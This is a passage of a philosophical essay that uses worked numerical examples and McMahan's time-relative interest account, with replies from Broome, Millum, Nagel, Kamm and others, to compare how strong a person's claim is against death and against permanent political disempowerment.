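| Becoming a captive | 400 | −80 | 480 |

If the strength of a claim depends only on the size of the loss, the ward and the subject have weaker claims than someone facing death, and the captive has a stronger one.

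The value of freedom does not affect the ranking. Suppose a free year is worth 20 units instead of 10, while the ward's year is still worth 7. Death now takes away 800 units and becoming a ward takes away 520, but the gap is still 280. Arguing that freedom is precious therefore cannot put the ward's claim above a claim against death. To do that, someone would have to show that life without power is worth less than nothing.

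She can still bring the two claims closer in strength. The ward loses 30% as much as the person who dies in the original figures, but 65% as much if the value of freedom is doubled. That matters to anyone who, like Voorhoeve, thinks the number of people on each side should count only when their claims are similar in strength.

Voorhoeve also thinks a person's claim is stronger the worse off they would be without help. Suppose each person's first 40 years were worth 400 units. Over her whole life, the woman who dies would have 400, the ward 680, the subject 560 and the captive 320, so giving extra weight to those with the least over a lifetime doesn't change the order. The order could change if we looked at how badly off people are each year, because the subject spends four decades at 4 units a year, while the woman who dies young never has a bad year. But to equal the loss of 400, the subject's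 loss of 240 would need two-thirds more weight, and the ward's loss would need more than three times the weight.

### When the two people differ in age

The result holds for one person who faces either fate, or for two people with the same prospects. It can fail when the two people have different amounts of life ahead of them.

Suppose a man of 80 has five free years left and a woman of 20 has sixty. If he dies, he loses 50 units. If she becomes a ward for the rest of her life, she loses 3 units a year for 60 years, or 180. Her claim is more than three times as strong as his, although her life as a ward would be well worth living. Her loss would be greater than that of anyone who died with fewer than 18 free years left, or fewer than 36 if she became a subject instead.

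The account has these implications because it makes the badness of death depend on how much life the person had left. This is usually one of its attractions. It explains why, as Nagel notes, people generally regard the death of Keats at 24 as tragic but not that of Tolstoy at 82.

Many people would still hesitate to let the old man die so that a young woman could keep her political rights. He would lose all the life he has left, while she would keep most of the value of hers. But the account measures how much each person loses, not what share of their future that is. Comparing how badly off each would be doesn't help his case either, because his 80 years, at 10 units a year, were worth 800, while her whole life as a ward would come to 620. McMahan also argues in his later work that losing further life is a lesser misfortune for someone who has already gained a lot from living.

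Someone who thinks the old man has the stronger claim could say that the figure of 7 for the ward is too low, or that death takes away more than good years. They could also give less weight to the young woman's distant years, as McMahan would if she had only a weak psychological connection to herself in old age.

### When subjugation is coming anyway

In the cases so far, the person who dies would otherwise have been free. Suppose instead that a bus kills a woman of 40 just before a coup that would have permanently disempowered her. She loses only the life she would have had under the new rulers. Her death costs her 280 units if she would have become a ward and 160 if she would have become a subject. If she would have become a captive, it leaves her 80 units better off.

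On these figures, the coup makes her prospects worse and so also makes her death appear to matter less. McMahan discusses similar cases, in which a death becomes less bad because the person's future has become less good, and says that this can seem "a double misfortune".

McMahan's own examples mostly concern people who would soon have died of something else. A bus kills Joe, who is twenty-nine and a half, and Schmoe, who has just turned thirty. An autopsy shows that Joe had a disease that would have killed him within two months. McMahan thinks that someone who had known this and could have saved only one of them should have saved Schmoe, who had more to lose. Joe's mother might reply that if he had died of the disease, everyone would have called it a tragedy, so an even earlier death can hardly be a minor loss. McMahan agrees that Joe suffered a terrible misfortune, because he lost a long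 future, but attributes it to the bus and the disease together, since the bus alone deprived him of only two months.

This reasoning gives absurd results in some cases. In one example, set during the charge of the Light Brigade, a soldier shoots a young officer whom another soldier would otherwise have shot seconds later. Nobody thinks that the officer lost only a few seconds of life. In 1988, McMahan proposed imagining away the whole chain of causes that led to the death. Neither soldier would have threatened the officer if there had been no war, but Joe would still have had the disease without the bus accident.

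The same method would give different losses for two women who die around the time of the coup. If soldiers shoot one as they seize power, she loses all 400 units, because without the coup she would have been alive and free. If a bus kills the other, she loses only 280, assuming the coup would have made her a ward.

In a later book, *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan doubts that a difference in causal history can matter this much. He describes a 20-year-old man who is killed by a bus a week before an aneurysm would have killed him, and says that learning this from the autopsy would hardly console the man's mother. We could imagine the man's life without the aneurysm too, then without the heart attack that would have killed him at 60 and the stroke that would have killed him at 80, but McMahan sees no principled place to stop. Feldman had suggested comparing such a death with a life in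 which the person does not die young, which McMahan finds arbitrary.

Even if there were a good place to stop, this approach would not restore the full loss of the woman hit by the bus. We would imagine away later deaths but not other evils, so the coup would remain and her death would still deprive her of 280 units.

*Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005), a reply to McMahan's book, rejects the idea that a second threat can make a death nearly harmless. Suppose that A kills B a few hours before a group of hit men would have done so. On McMahan's view, A harms B very little, though the hit men would have harmed him a great deal if A had not acted. The article instead explains the harm without comparing lives. It argues that dying harms people because they lose the basic powers on which all their other powers depend. The hit men's plan does not make B's powers any less valuable, so he suffers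 a serious harm whoever kills him. By the same reasoning, death could seriously harm a woman who is about to be permanently disempowered.

On this view, death is about equally harmful to nearly everyone, whether they would have lived for ten more years or twenty. Yet the article allows that a rescuer should save the person with twenty years left, because that person would benefit more. The amount of good life at stake therefore still matters in deciding whom to help.

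### Should a waiting wrong weaken a claim?

A rescuer who can do nothing about the coup should use the smaller figure, as McMahan's verdict on Joe suggests. Saving a woman who is about to become a ward gives her 280 units, while saving someone of the same age in a free country gives 400. This means that people who already face one injustice come second when help is short, which is uncomfortable, but people who are already ill come second too.

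The smaller figure applies only if the coup is beyond the rescuer's control. McMahan holds that an agent should consider what would happen if she broke the chain of causes at the point where she can intervene. If the rescuer can prevent both the death and the coup, 400 units depend on what she does. Likewise, the leader of the coup cannot excuse killing the woman by pointing out that he was going to subjugate her anyway, because he could have left her alive and free.

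A killer who had no part in the coup has a slightly better excuse, but still not a good one. McMahan thinks killing a person against her will is wrong mainly because it fails to respect her, and this does not depend on how much life she had left. Her claim against her killer can therefore remain at full strength even if her claim on a rescuer is weaker.

People can lose something of value even if they were never likely to keep it. Some philosophers have proposed that people are harmed only by missing out on what they were likely to have, to explain why failing to win the lottery harms no one. Wareham objects that pilots in the Battle of Britain were very likely to die, and their deaths still harmed them. Likewise, a woman whose country was almost certain to fall to a dictator still loses her freedom when it does.

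Neither stranger in the opening example faces a second threat, so whichever one the agent saves will live in freedom. The full figures therefore apply to both.

### Can one scale hold both futures?

All these sums assume that a free life, a subjugated life and a shorter life can be measured on a single scale. Hedonists can accept this easily because they measure only one kind of good. It is harder for objective-list theorists, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, have to decide how much achievement is worth as much as a given amount of love. They would also have to decide how much comfort makes up for having no say, and Nussbaum doubts that any amount does.

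People who plan health care already put death and illness on one scale. Millum notes that measures such as the quality-adjusted life year are meant to provide a common currency, and that they incorporate a comparative view of death's badness. Their use shows that the comparison is useful for planning, but not that the numbers are right. The measures were also designed for health rather than political subjection.

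The main result needs very little measurement. Suppose two women of 40 have the same prospect of a long, free life, and then one dies and the other becomes a subject. Since they started with the same prospect, the one left worse off has lost more. To tell which one that is, we only have to judge whether forty years as a subject are better than no more years at all. We don't need to know how much better, or how good the free life would have been.

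Even this judgement may have no exact answer. If some subjugated lives are only roughly comparable with an early death, the boundary at zero becomes a range within which neither claim is stronger. The captive may well fall in that range, since her years are only slightly worse than nothing, but it is hard to believe that the ward does.

The subtraction is also accurate only if the future leaves the value of the past unchanged. McMahan thinks that death can make a person's earlier efforts pointless, and subjugation could do the same to a woman who had spent twenty years building a free press. If subjugation damaged the value of her past more than death would, her claim against it would be stronger than calculated. But to reverse the ranking for the ward, the extra damage would have to exceed 280 units, or 70% of the value of her first forty years.

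Comparisons between people of different ages depend much more on the exact numbers. The woman of 20 loses more than the man of 80 if a year as a ward is worth 7 units. If it is worth 9.5, she loses only 30 units over sixty years, and he loses 50 by dying. Their losses are equal at about 9.2, and people who agree that the ward has a good life could easily disagree about whether a year of it is worth more or less than that.

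## How age and psychological connection change the ranking

The life comparative account counts a year of life the same whenever it comes. On this account, a good year at 75 matters as much to a woman of 20 as a good year at 21, and nobody has more to lose by dying than someone who has just begun to live. McMahan thinks this misdescribes what people have at stake in their futures. His version of the deprivation account, the time-relative interest account, gives less weight to a future year if the person now has only weak psychological ties to her future self. Decades of subjugation could change a person a great deal, so the discount could alter how her claim against disempowerment compares with a claim against death.

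### What makes a future worth caring about

The account starts from a thought experiment by Parfit, which McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. The body of one of three identical triplets is fatally injured. His brothers' bodies are healthy but have lost both brain hemispheres. A surgeon transplants one of the injured man's hemispheres into each brother's head, and two people wake up.

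People can survive the loss of a brain hemisphere, so if the surgeon had transplanted only one, the man would apparently have lived on in the body of the brother who received it. But he cannot be both of the people who wake up, because they are two different people. Parfit concluded that the man no longer exists, but that he has kept most of what mattered to him in staying alive. If so, a person's special concern for her own future rests on relations that usually accompany the fact that it will be hers, not on that fact itself.

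McMahan names three relations between a person's earlier and later selves. Psychological connections are direct links, such as remembering an earlier experience or keeping a character trait. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links, so a woman of 70 can be continuous with the girl she was at 10 even if she remembers nothing of that year. Continuity of consciousness requires only that the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness. McMahan, unlike Parfit, thinks all three require the same brain. On his view, if a perfect replica replaced him tomorrow, he would have no reason to look forward to its experiences as his own.

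These relations come in degrees, unlike identity, which either holds or does not. McMahan therefore makes the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depend on both the size of the benefit and the strength of the relations between her present and future selves. He gives no formula, but the simplest one multiplies the two. If a future year is worth *v* to the person living it, and the relations have a strength *w* between 0 and 1, her present interest in that year is *w* × *v*. Her interest in staying alive is the sum of these products over all her possible future years. Setting every *w* to 1 gives the life comparative account.

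### Why a fetus might lose less than a teenager

In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan holds that a person begins to exist between 22 and 28 weeks after conception, when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness. On the life comparative account, a fetus that dies at 28 weeks suffers a greater misfortune than a teenager who dies, because it loses more good years. McMahan finds this hard to believe. On his account, the fetus has almost no psychological ties to the adult who would have enjoyed those years, so it has only a weak interest in them.

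Public priorities suggest that many people agree. Millum (2015) reports in *Age and Death* that in 2008 the United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths and about 2.5 million other deaths. The country spends very little on research to prevent miscarriage, although many of its citizens think life begins at conception.

Bradley suggests another explanation, that death might harm a fetus enormously but matter less morally because a fetus has a lower moral status. Millum replies that people seem to think miscarriage does the fetus little harm, not that it does immense harm they are free to ignore. Dennis McKerlie, reviewing *The Ethics of Killing*, considers a further possibility, that a baby is not yet the kind of being whose loss can be tragic.

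Some of the alternatives support a discount for babies without supporting one for adults. Peter Singer thinks killing a person is normally worse than killing another kind of being because it thwarts her many preferences about the future, and a newborn has none. Joel Feinberg gives most weight to aims such as writing a book or raising a family. Millum calls all such views gradualist because they imply that death becomes worse as a child's mind develops. He thinks a normal five-year-old already meets the requirements for a full interest in her future. Someone could accept all this and still count every year of an adult's future equally. To discount an adult's distant years, she would also need to accept McMahan's claim about what grounds a person's concern for herself.

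### An adult who would adapt

Suppose a woman of 40 will either die or live under rulers who control her life. If she lives, she will be miserable for ten years, at −3 units a year. She will then adapt, and her last thirty years will be mildly good, at 2 units a year. Without a discount, this future is worth −30 + 60 = 30 units, so death would be worse for her.

Now suppose that her psychological ties to her future self have a strength of 1 over the first ten years and 0.4 over the next thirty. Her present interest in that future is −30 + (0.4 × 60) = −6. Subjugation is now worse for her than death, although each year would feel the same as before. The ranking switches when the weight on the later years falls below 0.5.

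When disempowerment and death are compared for the same person, this kind of discount cannot give the ward or the subject a stronger claim to avoid disempowerment than to avoid death. All their years are worth living, so the total stays positive however much the later years are discounted. The subject's 160 units would shrink to 88, but she would still have an interest in living. The ranking can switch only for someone whose bad years come soon and whose good years come late.

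A weight of 0.4 is also low for an adult. McMahan treats a man of 60 as strongly connected to himself throughout the next twenty years. In *Early Death and Later Suffering* he imagines an atheist who becomes a Christian at 90, and says the conversion would only marginally weaken the man's reasons to care about his future. By that standard, a woman who stops resenting her rulers remains much the same person. To bring the weight down to 0.4, subjugation would probably have to change her memories, character and aims as well.

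Broome objects that comparisons like this one form a cycle. He writes a life as a list of how well each period goes, so (1, −1, 4) is a life with a bad middle and a very good end. That life is better than (1, 1, 1), which is better than (1), a life that stops after the first period. But someone at the end of the first period might have only weak psychological ties to herself in the third. On the time-relative account, she could then be better off dying, which seems to make (1) better than (1, −1, 4).

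McMahan replies that only the first two comparisons are about which life is better. The third is about what the person has an interest in at one moment, so it cannot contradict them. Likewise, there is no contradiction in saying that the woman's life as a whole would be 30 units better if she lived on as a subjugated person, but that her interest at 40 is in dying.

This reply removes the contradiction but leaves open which of the two facts determines her claim. An agent who could spare her only one of the two fates should spare her death if claims follow the goodness of whole lives, and subjugation if they follow present interests. McMahan can say that the agent is acting for the sake of the woman who exists now, and that his account describes what she and the people who care about her have reason to want for her. Someone who sides with Broome can point out that at 60 she may be very glad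 to be alive.

Broome thinks conflicts of this kind make the account incoherent as a guide to action. He imagines a person who has strong ties at 30 to herself at 95, but only weak ties at 90 to that same later self, because her short-term memory has failed. At 90 she will need a painful treatment to survive for another five years. At 30 she would have reason to stop her later self from refusing it, even though she would have reason to refuse it at 90. McMahan doubts that the case is possible, since any memories of being 30 that she has at 95 must still have been in her brain at 90. He also thinks it can be rational to frustrate one's own later interests. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit large estates, expects to lose his idealism, and signs a document that will give the land away even if he later wants to keep it.

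But the Russian gives away his estates for the sake of his values, not to make his own life go better. A closer case is Ronald Dworkin's example of an intellectual who refuses in advance any life-saving treatment if she becomes demented, though she might be content then. McMahan thinks she can have an interest now in not surviving with dementia and an interest later in staying alive. Many people would find her decision reasonable, but they disagree about whether doctors should carry it out.

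### Losses that people live through

When the agent chooses between two people, one of them will live on under subjugation whatever happens to the other, and she will suffer each loss as it comes. In *Paradoxes of Abortion and Prenatal Injury*, McMahan (2006) argues that others may not discount those losses, even if she could reasonably do so in planning her own life. The people who will be injured by a bomb timed to explode in 150 years have no interests today, but that doesn't make planting it less wrong.

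McMahan illustrates the point with a pregnant woman who will suffer mild chronic pain for life unless she takes one of two pills. One pill kills the fetus painlessly. The other damages it, so that the child will have moderate chronic pain but a life worth living. He thinks she may take the first pill but not the second, because the first frustrates only the fetus's weak interest in living, while the second would frustrate the strong interest her child will have, day after day, in being free from pain.

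A woman may have an interest at 20, at 30 and at 40 in not being enslaved at 50. If each counted separately, an older victim would have a stronger claim than a younger one against the same loss, simply because she had lived longer. McMahan treats these as one interest that lasts through time and counts once, at the strength it has when the loss occurs. Counting it at its strongest instead would usually give the same result. But her interest in being free on Monday is distinct from her interest in being free on Tuesday, so the frustration of each can be added up, and a lifetime of subjugation frustrates a great many such interests.

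Death is an exception. A woman who dies before 60 never has the interest she would have had at that age, so McMahan judges her loss by the interest she has when she dies. This also answers another of Broome's cases, in which a baby and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in thirty years unless a doctor treats it now. The adult has the stronger interest today, but in thirty years the baby will have more to lose. Broome thinks that, under the account, the doctor should treat the adult and later wish she had treated the baby. Millum answers that only the interests at the time of death matter, so the doctor should treat the baby.

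McKerlie objects that little remains of McMahan's distinctive idea once future interests also count, because in most cases the result is the same as it would be without discounting. He is right about people who survive, so McMahan's account weakens claims against death but not claims against subjugation.

Discounting for weaker psychological connection could change the ranking of two adults. Suppose one free woman of 40 faces death and another faces life as a subject. If the first woman's next ten years have a weight of 1 and the following thirty a weight of 0.4, her loss falls from 400 units to 100 + 120 = 220. The second woman loses 6 units a year for forty years, or 240, which is not discounted. She now has the stronger claim, though she would rather be a subject than be dead. If the later weight were 0.8, which seems more realistic for a healthy adult, the first woman would lose 340 units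 and again have the stronger claim.

The same rule removes one argument for giving a man of 80 who loses five years of life a stronger claim than a woman of 20 who becomes a ward. Her distant losses count in full because she will live to suffer them.

### Two newborns

The discount is large for newborns, so a change in the ranking is hard to avoid. Millum imagines a hospital with a scarce drug for a disease that kills some newborns and blinds others. He assumes that a healthy life lasts 80 years, that a year of blindness is worth half a healthy year, and that a newborn's weak psychological ties to her future reduce the loss from her death to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Preventing a death then saves the equivalent of 20 healthy years, while preventing blindness saves 40.

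The same weight of a quarter gives these figures for babies who would otherwise have 80 free years at 10 units each:

| What happens to the newborn | Loss without a discount | Loss on the time-relative account |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 800 | 200 |
| Life as a ward | 240 | 240 |
| Life as a subject | 480 | 480 |

Even the comfortable ward now has a stronger claim than the baby who dies. But if the same baby could either die or live as a ward, death would still be worse for her, because her interest in 80 years as a ward would be a quarter of 560, or 140 units, which is more than zero. McMahan similarly concludes that a pregnant woman who has to take one of two pills, and whose own interests favour neither, should take the one that leaves her child alive and in pain.

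Millum welcomes the result about two babies. Anyone who thinks some deaths are worse than others, and that illness can be compared with death, must accept that preventing a disability can sometimes do more good than saving a life. He adds that the hospital need not treat the blind babies first, because the babies who would die are plausibly worse off and may therefore have priority. Voorhoeve's view of claims allows the same reply. The reply is harder to combine with a gradualist view, because someone who thinks death is only a slight misfortune for a newborn has less reason to count that newborn among the worst off.

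Campbell (2019), in *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, uses choices between newborns and young adults to argue that the discount leads to a circle. McMahan sets out the argument in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*. Alex and Ben are newborns, and an agent can bring about one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Alex dies at | Ben dies at |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 80 |
| Y | 30 | 80 |
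| Z | 70 | 0 |

Y seems better than X, because Alex gets thirty years and Ben loses nothing. Z seems better than Y if saving a man of 30 matters more than saving a newborn. And X seems better than Z, because if only one baby can live, it should be the one who would live longer. Campbell thinks we should break this circle by giving up the view that saving young adults matters more than saving newborns.

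McMahan accepts that the ranking is circular. He argues that Alex's thirty years in Y are a pure gain compared with X, much like the gain of someone who might never have existed, but a life that ends forty years too soon compared with Z. Because the same years count differently in each comparison, he doesn't expect the verdicts to form a consistent ranking. On his view, if all three outcomes are possible, the agent should choose Y. Alex cannot reasonably complain that she should have chosen Z, because if Y had not been available, she ought to have chosen X, and he would have died as a baby.

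Campbell also objects that the agent should then choose Y when X is available and Z when it is not, even though she would never choose X. McMahan accepts this too. With X available, Alex is no longer certain to grow up and have a strong interest in living past 30.

A parallel circle arises if Alex lives to old age as a subject in Y and as a free man in Z. Y beats X because life as a subject is better for him than an early death. Z beats Y because, if Alex will live either way, his loss of 480 units from subjugation outweighs Ben's loss of 200 from dying. And X beats Z if Ben would live a little longer in freedom than Alex. On McMahan's reasoning, a newborn's claim against subjugation outranks another newborn's claim against death only if the first baby will survive either way. Some people will take this as a reason to reject the discount. Others may find it no stranger than saying that a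 refugee has less reason to complain about a poor shelter if the only alternative was no shelter.

### Growing up in the worse life

The figures for newborns depend on the assumption that a girl who grows up as a subject will have strong interests that her subjugation frustrates. McMahan once used the same assumption to explain why injuring a fetus is wrong, but he now thinks it is often false.

McMahan's example is a woman who ignores medical advice during pregnancy and has a daughter with spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Because of her condition, the daughter receives different treatment from birth, takes up different activities and meets different people. As an adult she loves a husband she would otherwise never have met and children who would never have existed. A life without spina bifida would have been better for her overall, but it would have contained hardly anything she cares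 about. McMahan thinks there may never be a time when it would be rational for her to regret the injury. He calls this the divergent lives problem.

McMahan distinguishes two senses in which the injury might be worse for her. It is worse in the *life-comparative* sense because her life as a whole is less good, but it may not be worse in the *interest-based* sense, because the interests she actually has are better satisfied in this life than they would have been in the other. He thinks the interest-based sense matters more. Most people believe there is a stronger reason to save a man of 60, who would then live to 80, than to ensure that someone who will live to 80 comes into existence instead of someone else who will live to 60. Either act adds twenty years, but only the man of 60 has an interest in getting them.

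If a harm at the start of life is worse only in the life-comparative sense, causing it is much like creating a less fortunate person in place of a more fortunate one. McMahan thinks we have underestimated the reason to create the better-off person, so he does not conclude that causing such a harm is trivial. But he accepts that we have a weaker reason to avoid injuring a fetus than to avoid doing equal harm to an existing person.

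Suppose a coup happens on the day a girl is born, and she grows up as a subject. Her friends, her marriage and her children all depend on how her life has gone. At 40 she may rationally be glad that she did not get the freer life she would have had without the coup. Her loss would then have less weight than the 480 units in the table, and might no longer outrank the death of another newborn.

The divergent lives problem is less serious for subjugation than for an injury that nobody can undo, because her rulers are still subjugating her. She can be glad that she met her husband and still want to choose where they live from tomorrow. Each time her rulers overrule her, they frustrate a plan she actually has. Freeing her at 40 would let her pursue such plans without taking her family away. The problem therefore weakens her complaint about the coup much more than her complaint about still being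 ruled.

In *It Might Have Been!*, McMahan also separates distinctive interests, such as the success of a particular marriage, from generic ones that a person would have in any life. His main example of a generic interest is avoiding suffering. If an interest in running one's own life is generic too, as Scanlon's list of generic reasons suggests, the girl has it however she grows up. But a girl who has never known anyone to be free may form only the plans that her rulers allow. McMahan describes a child whose injured hands prevent her from becoming a pianist but never frustrate that ambition, because she never forms it.

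McKerlie doubts that this should settle what is in her interest. He asks why a person who can be wrong about which life is best for her overall can't also be wrong about her time-relative interests. This is essentially the question about adaptive preferences, and an objective-list theorist will answer it in favour of the girl's claim.

Adults have a stronger claim because they already have projects and attachments that losing their freedom disrupts. A woman of 40 who loses her freedom may later find a new life that she would not give up, as might a philosopher who missed out on the job she wanted and then married a colleague at her second choice. McMahan considers the problem much less significant in such cases, because the harm frustrates strong interests that she has when it happens.

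### Why suffering keeps its weight

Discounting all future years has an unpleasant consequence if the bad ones come last. Suppose the woman of 40 would have ten fairly good years under her rulers, at 3 units each, followed by thirty bad ones at −2 each. Without a discount, her future is worth 30 − 60 = −30. With a weight of 0.4 on the later years, it is worth 30 − 24 = 6, and the account implies that she has an interest in living through all forty years.

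McMahan resists this by treating benefits and suffering differently. He describes a fetus that will die painlessly unless doctors treat it. If they do, it will have a few pleasant weeks and some neutral years, then months of intense suffering before it dies. The fetus has almost no psychological ties to the child who would suffer, but McMahan thinks it would be wrong to treat it. On his Asymmetric Interest Account, the reason to give someone future benefits weakens with her psychological distance from them, but the reason to prevent her future suffering does not.

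On this view, the bad years in the example keep their full weight, so the woman's future is again worth −30. The case where her bad years come first is unaffected, because only the good years are in the distant future. Keeping the full weight of suffering can therefore only make it easier for a terrible form of subjugation to outrank death.

It also limits the divergent lives problem. McMahan thinks that whether something is worse for a particular person matters a good deal when it is the lack of a benefit, but much less when it is suffering. A girl who grows up as a ward has mostly lost benefits, so her complaint weakens if she has no reason to regret her life. If she grows up as a captive, her suffering counts heavily whatever she might have been instead.

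McMahan considers the worry that no baby should live, if its future suffering counts against letting it live and its future happiness doesn't count in favour. He replies that happiness can make up for suffering even when it gives nobody a reason to create the person who would enjoy it. But he allows that if a being has very weak psychological ties between one period of its life and another, later pleasure may not compensate the self who suffered earlier. The same might be true, to a lesser degree, of a subject whose contented old age follows ten wretched years.

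McMahan also leans towards a milder version, on which distant benefits give some reason to act even if nobody has a present interest in them. This would explain, for example, why most people would treat a fetus that would suffer for a few weeks after treatment and later have many happy years.

Nils Holtug has charged McMahan with actualism, the view that only interests that actually exist at some time can matter. On that view, the happiness a fetus would have enjoyed does not matter if it dies, because the interest in that happiness never arose. McMahan replies that he rejects actualism because it cannot guide a choice that determines which interests will exist, and because it tends to approve of whatever the agent does. In his example, the suffering is a reason not to treat the fetus, even though the interest in avoiding that suffering will never exist if the doctors do nothing. The milder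 version answers more of Holtug's objection, since it also gives some weight to the lost happiness.

Broome would go further. He points out that, looking back, dying as an infant would have been a great loss to him, because he would have missed nearly everything he has enjoyed. McMahan replies that nobody can frustrate a backward-looking interest of this kind, because Broome would never have had it if he had died as an infant. And if such interests gave reasons to save infants, they would also give reasons against contraception, since people can be just as glad that their parents conceived them.

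### When subjugation remakes a mind

The discount matters most for adults if their rulers change who they are. In his book, McMahan describes a fatal disease whose treatment saves the patient but causes total amnesia and radically changes her character. McKerlie explains that McMahan uses the example to show that a person facing such a change has no strong interest in what happens to her afterward.

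Suppose rulers do this to a woman of 40 and then keep her as a subject for forty years, and her ties to her later self have a strength of only 0.1. Her interest in that future falls from 160 units to 16. If her free future would have kept its full value of 400, she loses 384 units, almost as much as she would lose by dying. If she became a ward after the same treatment, she would lose 372 units instead of 120. Making her comfortable would reduce her loss very little, because she has little connection to the person who would mostly benefit. This fits Nagel's remark that a man whose brain injury leaves him like a contented infant suffers a loss nearly as severe as death.

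There is a reason to discount these years, even though the woman survives and others normally shouldn't discount a survivor's losses. McMahan judges death by the victim's interests when she dies because her later interests never come into being. Similarly, when rulers replace the woman's mind, the plans and attachments she would have had at 60 never form, and the woman who lives in her place has different ones.

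If the captive's later years are good, her loss can at most equal that of someone who dies. Years of suffering could make it greater. In *It Might Have Been!*, McMahan adapts a case from Bernard Williams in which a forty-hour process replaces all of a woman's memories, beliefs and character traits while she remains conscious. It would be rational for her to fear torture that she knew would follow immediately. McMahan suggests that a person's concern about suffering may depend less on psychological ties than her other concerns do. If so, a captive's later suffering would count in full even if her mind had been replaced, and she would lose more than someone who dies.

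The woman's new self might be happy and want to go on living. McMahan discusses a similar conflict in people with severe dementia and treats it almost as a choice between two people. He gives more weight to the earlier self, who lived most of the life and was then at her best. McKerlie objects that weak ties between the two selves matter in both directions. If they protect the later self from the earlier one's wishes, they should also reduce the harm that the later life does to the earlier self. He suggests that a better argument for respecting the earlier wishes is that the patient never gave them up, since the disease destroyed her ability to think about them.

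That argument is even stronger if a woman's rulers rewrite her mind, because she has not changed it herself, as she would have if someone had persuaded her to accept her position. The argument supports her claim to be saved from the change beforehand, but it does not show that anyone may kill the contented person who exists afterwards, who has a strong interest of her own in staying alive.

Real oppression usually changes people slowly. If the woman's ties to her later self weakened evenly from 1 to 0.1 over forty years under oppression, their average strength would be 0.55, and her interest in that future would be worth 88 units. She would lose 312 units, compared with 240 if she stayed much the same and 384 if her rulers remade her at once.

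## What deprivation leaves out

If death is bad only because of the good life it takes away, it should be no worse than any other misfortune that takes away as much good. Rubio (2021) argues in *Death's Shadow Lightened* that people don't see death this way. He compares an epidemic that kills everyone in a remote village with ordinary misfortunes. Card players who expected to win millions have bad luck at a casino and go on to live middling lives. A pension fund loses money and cuts its payments by a fifteenth. Hackers take down a dating website for a day, and many users never meet the partners who would have made them happy. Even if the victims lose the same total amount of good in each case, the epidemic seems far worse than the others.

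Rubio uses these cases to defend Epicurus. If deprivation is a mundane harm, and death involves no other serious harm, people have little reason to dread death. Other philosophers think death harms people in some further way. This further harm would strengthen a claim against death, but it would also strengthen a claim against permanent disempowerment if disempowerment harms people in the same way.

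The cases are weak evidence of a further harm. Many retirees share the pension fund's losses, so each loses much less than a villager does. A card player might lose as much as a villager, but he still gets a middling life of normal length. The villager is therefore worse off and has a stronger claim for that reason alone. Rubio also notes that psychologists call life a "sacred value", which people resist trading against other goods. This resistance could make the epidemic seem worst even if the villagers lost only their futures.

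### The value of being alive

In a later version of his essay on death, Nagel imagines setting aside everything that makes a person's experience better or worse, and writes that what remains is "emphatically positive". On this view, a life can be worth living even if the bad things in it outweigh the good. *Stoic Reflections on Thomas Nagel's Account of Death* describes this as the claim that existence is good at its baseline. Nagel does not see the same value in mere bodily survival. He thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now that ends in death twenty years later.

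In a lecture for Open Yale Courses (2008), the philosopher Shelly Kagan compares life to a container. On the neutral container theory, a life is worth only what its contents are worth, while on the valuable container theory, being alive is worth something too.

Suppose that the yearly figures used so far measure only the contents of each life, and that being alive adds 3 units a year. A free year is then worth 13 units instead of 10, and the losses over forty years are as follows:

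| What happens at 40 | Value of each later year | Net loss, contents only | Net loss with the value of being alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | None | 400 | 520 |
| Becoming a ward | 10 | 120 | 120 |
| Becoming a subject | 7 | 240 | 240 |
| Becoming a captive | 1 | 480 | 480 |

Survivors keep the extra 3 units a year, so their losses don't change. The loss from death grows and now exceeds the captive's loss. As a share of the loss from death, the ward's loss falls from 30% to 23%, and the subject's falls from 60% to 46%.

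The captive's claim is weaker than the claim against death once being alive is worth more than 2 units a year, because her years are then good on balance. If the contents of her years were worth −5, an extra 3 units would not be enough. Nagel accepts that sufficiently great evils can outweigh the value of being alive. Kagan discusses a "fantastic" version of the valuable container theory, on which nothing in a life could outweigh that value. On this version, no form of disempowerment could be worse than death, but neither could endless torture, which is a good reason to reject it.

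Adding the extra units also risks counting the value of being alive and conscious twice. Someone who rates the captive's life at −2 after considering everything about it has already included that value. Nagel's view is most useful as a warning to people who judge a life by listing its pleasures and pains.

Critics can doubt that anything valuable remains once the contents are gone. Someone might spend an hour looking at a blank wall, with no pleasure, boredom or interesting thoughts. If the hour seems worth having because she is curious about the wall, a neutral container theorist can count her curiosity as part of the contents. Nagel's own examples of goods basic to human life are perception, desire, activity and thought, and captivity can take away much of these. If the captive keeps only 1 of the 3 extra units, her year is worth −1 and she loses 560 units, more than the 520 she would lose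 by dying. So even if Nagel is right, the captive's claim is weaker than the claim against death only if she keeps most of what makes being alive valuable.

### Insult and extinction

In *Morality, Mortality* (1993) and *Almost Over* (2020), Frances Kamm accepts that death deprives people of good life but thinks it is bad for other reasons too. One of her reasons comes from a puzzle raised by the Roman poet Lucretius. A person could have had a longer life by being born earlier as well as by dying later, but hardly anyone minds having been born late. Kamm thinks this is because death happens to someone who already exists. It takes away a life they had, makes them worse off than they were, ends their hope of a good future, and destroys them. Kamm calls these "insult factors", but they don't require anyone to show the person contempt, and they are as present in a fatal heart attack as in a murder.

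Permanent disempowerment shares most of these features. A coup takes freedom away from people who had it and makes their lives worse. It also ends some hopes, though fewer than death does. The ward can't hope to vote again but can still hope for grandchildren. A girl born after the coup never had freedom to lose, so in this respect her complaint is weaker than her mother's.

The yearly figures should already include any resentment the victims of a coup feel, so the fact that they live to feel the insult, unlike the dead, should not count as a further harm. Insult in Kamm's sense also can't depend on feelings, because then the dead could not suffer it.

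If the insult of losing power is as bad as the insult of dying, including it doesn't change the order of the claims. Suppose it adds 50 units to each loss. The loss is then 450 units for death, 170 for becoming a ward, 290 for becoming a subject and 530 for becoming a captive. The ward's and the subject's claims rise slightly relative to the claim against death, to 38% and 64% of its size. For the ward's claim to be stronger than the claim against death, the insult of losing power would have to be more than 280 units worse than the insult of dying. It is hard to see why it would be, since death takes away her freedom along with everything else.

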